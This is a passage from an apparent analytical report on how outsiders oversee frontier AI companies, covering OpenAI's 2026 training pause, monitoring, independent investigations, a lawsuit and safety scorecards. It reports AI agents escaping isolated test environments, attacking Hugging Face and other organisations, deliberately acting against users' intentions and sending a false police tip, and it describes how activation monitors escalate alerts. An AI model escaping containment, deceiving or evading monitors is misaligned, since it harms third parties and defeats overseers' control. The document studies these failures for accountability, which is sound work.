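Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that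 Astra met the Critical threshold, and it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI therefore confirmed the threshold only when it had safeguards ready. The tests may have taken that long, since they included experts trying to use Astra to break into a well-protected browser and operating system. But with safeguards ready, confirming the threshold was much less of a burden for OpenAI than it would have been on 7 August. In OpenAI's favour, it announced the possibility as soon as it could not exclude it, and it accepted some delay without waiting for proof. A company that followed only the incentive in the invented example could have kept quiet until the evidence was stronger.

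### The price of closer monitoring

OpenAI also required new monitoring for training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. A detector checks the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This makes staff well below the chief executive responsible for pausing a run, and makes pausing the default when they are unsure.

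OpenAI said that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, which also happens during reinforcement learning, when the model attempts its tasks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", but monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total computing power. If a developer uses 30 of its 100 units of computing power for monitored inference, the monitoring takes 6 units, or 6% of the total. OpenAI has not published the real share and says the computing power needed for monitoring varies a lot between tasks.

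This is an example of an alignment tax, the money, time or performance a developer gives up to build a system safely. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power to build a stronger model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model responsible for the July break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do.

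### Whether the rule caused the pause

Some reporters treated the slowdown as OpenAI obeying its own rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the delay as required by the framework. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold and that OpenAI had determined Astra posed a Critical risk. At that point, however, OpenAI had said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

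OpenAI's explanations do not show how much its safety rule and the break-in each contributed to the slowdown. Its post of 18 August gave both as reasons, whereas *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. A company whose model has just attacked another business might well stop to repair its systems even without a framework. The controls specific to Astra are better evidence that the rule affected OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI introduced them when it found that the model might be Critical, and Astra had played no part in the attack.

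OpenAI was also changing the framework while applying it. In the 2025 version, the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. On 28 September, four weeks after declaring Astra Critical, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

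So the rule seems to have constrained OpenAI even while OpenAI was revising it. The announced changes were mostly stricter than the old text. For instance, OpenAI now believed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But when a company revises a rule in the middle of a case, even to make it stricter, it is writing the standard it has to pass. Outsiders could read OpenAI's reasons for thinking that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, but they had no Critical standard fixed in advance to check those reasons against.

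It is also unclear who was applying the rules inside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July, just before these decisions, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI paused again in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and was prompted by a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites. If the dates OpenAI later gave are right, the pause began five days before the public heard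 of it.

An incident triggered this second pause, rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI's monitors had caught a model doing something it should not have been able to do, which is harder to explain away than an ambiguous test score. A rule that requires a company to stop after such an incident may therefore be easier to enforce than one that depends on an estimate of what a model could do, but it takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

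### What two cases can establish

In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's two-week pause comes closest to a counterexample, but it does not clearly refute him, because it was short, covered only part of the training, and might have happened after the break-in even without a policy. Still, OpenAI delayed valuable work at what it called "great cost", and it did not invoke the exception for rivals in any of its posts about Astra in August and September.

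Both cases fit the explanation that a developer keeps its rules when it can meet them within weeks and changes them when they might delay it for years. OpenAI could build the safeguards it needed for Astra in less than a month, while Anthropic saw no way to reach its next security standard without a long pause. But OpenAI had also just suffered a public scandal, which made caution more attractive, and the two companies' frameworks dealt with different dangers. With only two cases, we cannot tell how much each of these differences mattered.

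The cases show that safety frameworks are more than publicity but less than reliable limits. Anthropic's staff built protections that Karnofsky thinks they would not otherwise have built, but the company was free to remove its most important limit before that limit applied.

We know about both cases because the companies announced them. A company that quietly judged a dangerous model to be just below a threshold would have nothing to announce, so the failure Karnofsky felt pressure towards is also the hardest to observe from outside. Finding out how often it happens would require access to the test results, draft reports and internal messages behind many threshold decisions, especially those in which a company decided that a model had not crossed the threshold.

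## What outside investigators could learn from inside the companies

In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments that should have been isolated and broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The escapes were technical failures, but people at the companies had decided how closely to watch the agents, and later decided how soon to tell others and how much to let outsiders examine. Both companies have since let independent researchers work on their premises.

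### How long the companies took to notice

The largest known incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed much of the sequence:

- May: OpenAI's teams notice agents acting in unexpected ways and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.
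- 7 July: OpenAI begins the tests that lead to the attack.
- 11 to 13 July: About 700 agents attack Hugging Face, until Hugging Face cuts off their access.
- 13 to 19 July: Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has detected an attack, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible. This date comes from Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.
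- 26 August: OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports.

OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and contacted the FBI. OpenAI's chief scientist later admitted that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible.

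OpenAI had received warnings before July. Its teams saw escapes in May, the same month that the nonprofit evaluator METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the agents that four large developers used internally. OpenAI had taken part in the study, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from isolated environments.

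So staff had seen smaller escapes before the July attack. If they had come to accept them, this was normalization of deviance. If they reported the escapes but the reports didn't reach managers, the cause was structural secrecy. If managers read the reports and kept to their schedule anyway, the cause was incentives or a conflict of values. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what managers heard between May and July.

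Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. OpenAI also paused part of its training in August.

OpenAI's announcement in late July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever escaped unnoticed. The Center for AI Safety reports that several had, and that they had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April. The earliest escape had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months.

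Another Anthropic incident had a smaller effect but was also slow to come to light. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That month, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

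These delays do not show which company is more careful. An attack by 700 agents on a company with its own security team is easier to notice than one false message, and Anthropic found its April escape because it went looking. Counts of reported incidents can mislead for the same reason. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and finds 80, while another has 200 and finds 20. If both report everything they find, the second will report a quarter as many incidents as the first despite having twice as many.

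### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who was contracting for METR. They planned to spend two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer their questions and fill gaps in the data, so they spent six days there in total.

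OpenAI at first gave the researchers about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last of the extra visits, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, which it had found with a simpler and broader search. If the researchers had left after two days, they would have based their conclusions on the first, much smaller set.

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered:

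- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour, which OpenAI asked to include.

The investigators agreed to leave out everything else, including the escapes in May, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and learned a great deal about the agents, but had no mandate to find out why the company had failed to notice them.

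OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also changed the emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on drafts.

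METR took no payment, but its team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also knew that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and they admit that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

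The investigators also had more material than they could read, so they relied on AI to analyse it. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of those that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

The investigation fell well short of what METR had proposed for such cases in a document published the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, investigations into the root causes of the most serious incidents. As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour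 disappears. This work could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators had agreed not to study the causes in training, and they could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

The official inquiries into Challenger and Three Mile Island went further than METR's proposal by tracing a warning from the engineer who wrote it to the managers who never acted on it. They could do this partly because they could compel people to testify. The root causes in METR's proposal are mainly a model's motives and the training that produced them. The kind of investigation METR proposes might explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but someone would still have to find out why nobody at OpenAI was watching them.

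OpenAI had no obligation to invite the investigators, and it gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". But Cotra told Axios that the industry also needs agreed rules that someone enforces "uniformly and fairly".

### Longer stays inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

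Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued well for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures for handling a model, such as whether its monitors cover every use of it. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model learns very little about those procedures.

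Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's team had started to get this access. Six METR employees have workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

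On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would send staff to work inside the company. Each organisation has its own terms. The table compares both arrangements with the August investigation.

| | August investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside | Six days | Over eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
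| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | Anthropic grants employee-like access | OpenAI and each assessor agree it, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access |
| Who may redact or delay | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Anthropic can redact non-public information but not veto conclusions | OpenAI can request redactions and wants time to fix problems before publication |
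| Who publishes | METR | METR | The assessors, though Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Who pays | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | METR and Transluce take no fee, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September, which include time to fix problems. A short delay is reasonable if a report reveals a security flaw that criminals could use. If the report shows that managers ignored a warning, a delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its reply.

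Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The full findings could matter more than the public report, because the committee can halt a release and will see the evidence that OpenAI removes from the published version.

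Apollo's terms most restrict the kind of evidence that would reveal an organisational failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a test short to meet a launch date. If the manager gave the order verbally, there may be no document to prove it. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

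Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would deter many people with a complaint about their managers. OpenAI replied that such work has no set standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

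Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities, though only within one large training run.

Gyges (2026) criticizes Anthropic's arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself discloses that it shares a building with some AI companies' staff and that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant might have to withdraw from an audit because of such ties.

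Because METR refuses payment, it has one fewer reason to please Anthropic. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to continue. Amodei's comparison with banking fails on this point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for writing a report it dislikes.

### California's lawsuit

California can demand information without a company's permission. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The suit accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of misleading the public about safety and of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

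The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state's investigators of more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, although it had made only 27 public, as Xinhua reports. If this is right, someone who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have missed about two thirds of the incidents. But the state may have asked about a wider range of incidents than OpenAI considered worth publishing, and the unpublished ones may have been minor. An independent list of all the incidents, with their severity, would help settle whether OpenAI hid anything serious.

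OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, as Boone reports. Anthropic's escapes lend some support to his claim that the problem is shared. But a common problem can still be foreseeable, and the court must decide whether OpenAI misled people about its own practices.

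Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change those practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. Otherwise, the orders and the loss of profits would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

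### What access reveals and what companies can withhold

METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic revealed that the company found it plausible that AI had sped up its research by more than a factor of two, which nobody could have learned from the company's public documents. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

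In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the speedup than "less than two". The number matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the earlier pace of progress.

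Anthropic's public statement matched the company's central estimate, so it was not false, but it made a close decision look clear. Holden Karnofsky had described strong pressure inside the company to find that models were below their thresholds. This case fits his description, though it does not show that the pressure caused the wording.

METR's staff spent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Inside access let outsiders see that Anthropic was uncertain too, but it didn't remove the uncertainty.

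Readers have to take much of this on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, and releasing such information during a race could make everyone less safe. But a company could give the same reason for removing embarrassing evidence, and only METR and Anthropic have seen what was removed.

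A developer that expects bad findings can also refuse to let anyone in. The companies that have admitted investigators may therefore be more careful than the rest, or at least more confident about what the investigators will find. A state can subpoena a company that refuses, but a state that goes to court chooses its evidence to win the case, much as Musk's lawyers did.

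## Scorecards and audits of company practice

Some companies don't let in the evaluators who work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Scorecards can cover those companies too, because scorecards are based mainly on published documents. One of the broadest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine developers. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI.

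### How the AI Safety Index works

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They used company documents, research papers, news reports and standard safety test results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

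The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert gave a company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

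| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

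Existential safety covers a company's plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and might escape control. Reviewers graded companies against a fixed standard, not against one another, and some set that standard very high. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) quotes one reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asking for proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. A company could become much safer and still fail by that standard, so these low grades are a poor measure of how much good its safety research does.

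The governance grade is narrow, with three of its four indicators concerning whistleblowing and the fourth concerning the company's legal structure. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy was reasonable as written, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade someone to criticise the company.

Most of the reviewers' comments about who can stop a launch appear under safety frameworks instead. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and that Google DeepMind has not made clear who could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

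The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, because reviewers found the document more detailed than its rivals'. The grade alone does not show that the company had withdrawn its central promise.

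### What a framework score measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI (2025), covers only what companies had promised in writing. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% if it addresses the criterion partly, 50% if moderately, 75% if well and 100% if it could hardly do better, with 10% and 90% also possible. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may").

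The criteria belong to four groups, which count equally. They concern how a company identifies dangers, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what safeguards it uses, and how it governs risk, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them. Anthropic's scores on some of the governance criteria show how this works:

| Criterion | Score | What Anthropic's framework contained |
|---|---|---|
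| Staff can report violations | 90% | An anonymous channel and protection from retaliation |
| A senior official oversees risk | 75% | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions |
| Outsiders audit the company | 75% | A roughly yearly review, but only of whether it follows procedures |
| Internal auditors check AI risk | 25% | Some independent checks, but no internal audit function |
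| The board has a risk committee | 25% | The board receives reports but has no such committee |
| Managers have a risk committee | 0% | Nothing |

With the remaining governance criteria, and more weight on those that Stelling and colleagues thought important, Anthropic scored 49% for governance. It scored 26%, 21% and 41% in the other three groups. Its average across the four groups was 34%, the highest overall score of the twelve.

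These scores are for an old version of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. The board has since set up a safety and risk committee, and the company has dropped its promise to pause, which had scored 50%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, cutting one from 50% to zero would lower the overall score by less than one percentage point. The actual weights could make the effect larger, but a total of dozens of criteria is a poor way to notice that a company has dropped one important promise.

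The median score was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, where scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Seven of the twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft's scored highest, at 50%. A zero means that the framework doesn't mention internal audit of AI risk. Amazon and Meta may well have internal auditors, as listed companies normally do, but their frameworks don't commit those auditors to examining AI risk. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

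A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that much better frameworks are feasible today. The existing provisions are good evidence that a company can promise each measure, but weaker evidence that a frontier developer could manage them all. Two of the best governance provisions, a risk committee of managers and a yearly outside audit, come from the Abu Dhabi company G42. The study discloses that SaferAI, the scorers' own organisation, helped G42 write its framework, and so helped shape part of the standard with which the study compares other companies.

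### Promises to the White House

Companies also make promises outside their frameworks. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, including to test models for dangers and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

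The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores it reports.)

A company could score zero on protecting its weights without having broken its promise, because the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how they did it. Publishing too much detail could also help a thief. High scores can be just as uninformative. The average for watermarking (marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them) was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce neither passed automatically.

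Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. One commitment, for example, was to "empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean many different things. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and at first disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements. They agreed on the other three-quarters, but two people guessing at random would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for precise commitments and require companies to show publicly how they have met them.

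### How far the scorecards agree

The scorecards put the companies they share in nearly the same order:

| Company | Future of Life Institute (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Made no commitments |

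This agreement would be more reassuring if the scorecards were independent, but all three rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers set the grades.

The two scorecards that grade governance separately rank companies differently. Google DeepMind came third for governance in the Index, but its 12% for risk governance from Stelling and colleagues was the lowest of the five companies in the table. xAI failed governance in the Index yet scored 16% from Stelling and colleagues, slightly above both Google DeepMind and Meta. The Index's governance grade mostly covers whistleblowing, while Stelling and colleagues' framework score covers committees, audits and decision rules. Neither measures whether a warning would stop a launch. Judging that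 requires looking at particular criteria, such as whether anyone below the chief executive can block a release.

### Credit for publishing

A company can gain points by describing its safety work well, whether or not the work is good. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a careful company whose document lacks detail could score below a careless one that writes well.

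One of the Index's ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. If all ten counted equally, that indicator could be worth up to 0.07 points of the overall score. Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer it. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, so a company can gain points for agreeing with the institute.

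Such indicators can change the ranking of companies with close scores but do not explain the large gaps. The top four companies would stay in the same order if the institute removed information sharing from the overall score. But a company that publishes little also loses marks in other domains, because the reviewers have less evidence of good practice.

OpenAI's first place in the White House study is a clearer example of a company getting credit for publishing. OpenAI received a point for advancing AI safety research, although it disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, because Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them. The point is therefore evidence that OpenAI did some safety research, but not that it gave the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

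xAI shows how a written promise can differ from conduct. Its framework committed it to sharing test results, but in 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them, as Stelling and colleagues point out. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them, and the final version of the framework, published that August, left them out.

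Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The fines may encourage companies to keep their promises, but they also give companies a reason to write "we may" instead of "we will".

Mistral, the French developer that came last in the Index, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This is a fair complaint about some indicators, such as one that rewards companies for preventing users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But Mistral could publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models, and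 it had published neither.

Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Less worried reviewers might have given higher grades for existential safety. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

### High scores and serious incidents

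In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of the Index, both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) called these incidents "unprecedented". The incidents don't show that the Index had the order wrong, because the two companies have some of the most capable agents and may test them more than their rivals do, so there are more opportunities for something to go wrong. Suppose one developer runs ten million agent tasks with one serious escape per million, and another runs one million tasks with three per million. The first will have ten escapes and the second three, although the first is safer per task. Companies that publish a lot about safety may also be more willing to report their failures, which would raise both their scores and their count of known incidents.

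However, the incidents show that a top score implies little protection. Anthropic received the best grade in the Index, a C+, yet it took about three months to notice that one of its models had escaped.

The reviewers also complained that companies hardly examined the risks of internal deployment. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said that some of this testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely. This disclosure gave the reviewers something specific to criticise, while companies that said nothing avoided such scrutiny.

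Researchers could test whether the scores predict incidents by comparing older editions of the Index with the incidents that followed. They would need an incident count that did not depend on what companies chose to report, and they would need to adjust for how much each company used its models. Even then, nine companies would be too few for a firm answer.

### What an internal auditor would check

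Better evidence requires access to information that companies do not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". A company's own internal auditors can also check whether its rules and controls work. They report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they check can't decide what the directors hear.

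*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan based on the company's largest risks and submit it to the board for approval. The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) and how people make decisions about it.

An audit of decisions shows whether a company finds out in time what its model can do and acts on it, which testing the model does not show. Suppose a developer's rules require a safety committee to review every model before launch. An auditor could take the last ten launches, compare the date of each review with the release date, and check whether the summary for the chief executive matched the testers' full report. If the company had launched three models before their reviews, that would be a serious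 finding even if all ten models were harmless. Such an audit could have caught Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India. An audit of monitoring might have revealed before July 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that went on to attack Hugging Face.

Audits of a company's decision-making also stay useful for longer than tests of its models. Gomez and colleagues point out that test results go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around a model's safeguards, while committees and reporting lines change slowly. Auditing them also costs less and needs fewer AI specialists. It can't replace model testing, though, because a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still miss a dangerous ability in a model.

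In 2023, OpenAI's directors thought they could not trust what the chief executive told them. Internal auditors could have given them information that did not pass through him. But auditors who work for the company may hesitate to criticise its founders, and giving them access to sensitive technical information creates another way for it to leak. An outside firm would be more independent but could increase the security risk. Yearly audits may also be too slow for a company that releases a major model every few months, while more frequent ones would take up more of the safety staff's time. Auditors can only report what they find, so the directors would still have to be willing to overrule the managers.

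## Surveys, anonymous accounts and staff letters

An internal auditor can ask employees what they have seen and check their answers against company records. Few developers have firmly committed to such audits, so the public mostly hears from employees through reporters and open letters. Researchers have also surveyed experts on AI risk, although most of them work outside the companies.

### What experts expect from competition

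Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, which repeats its questions so that participants can learn from one another before giving a final answer. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed them all.

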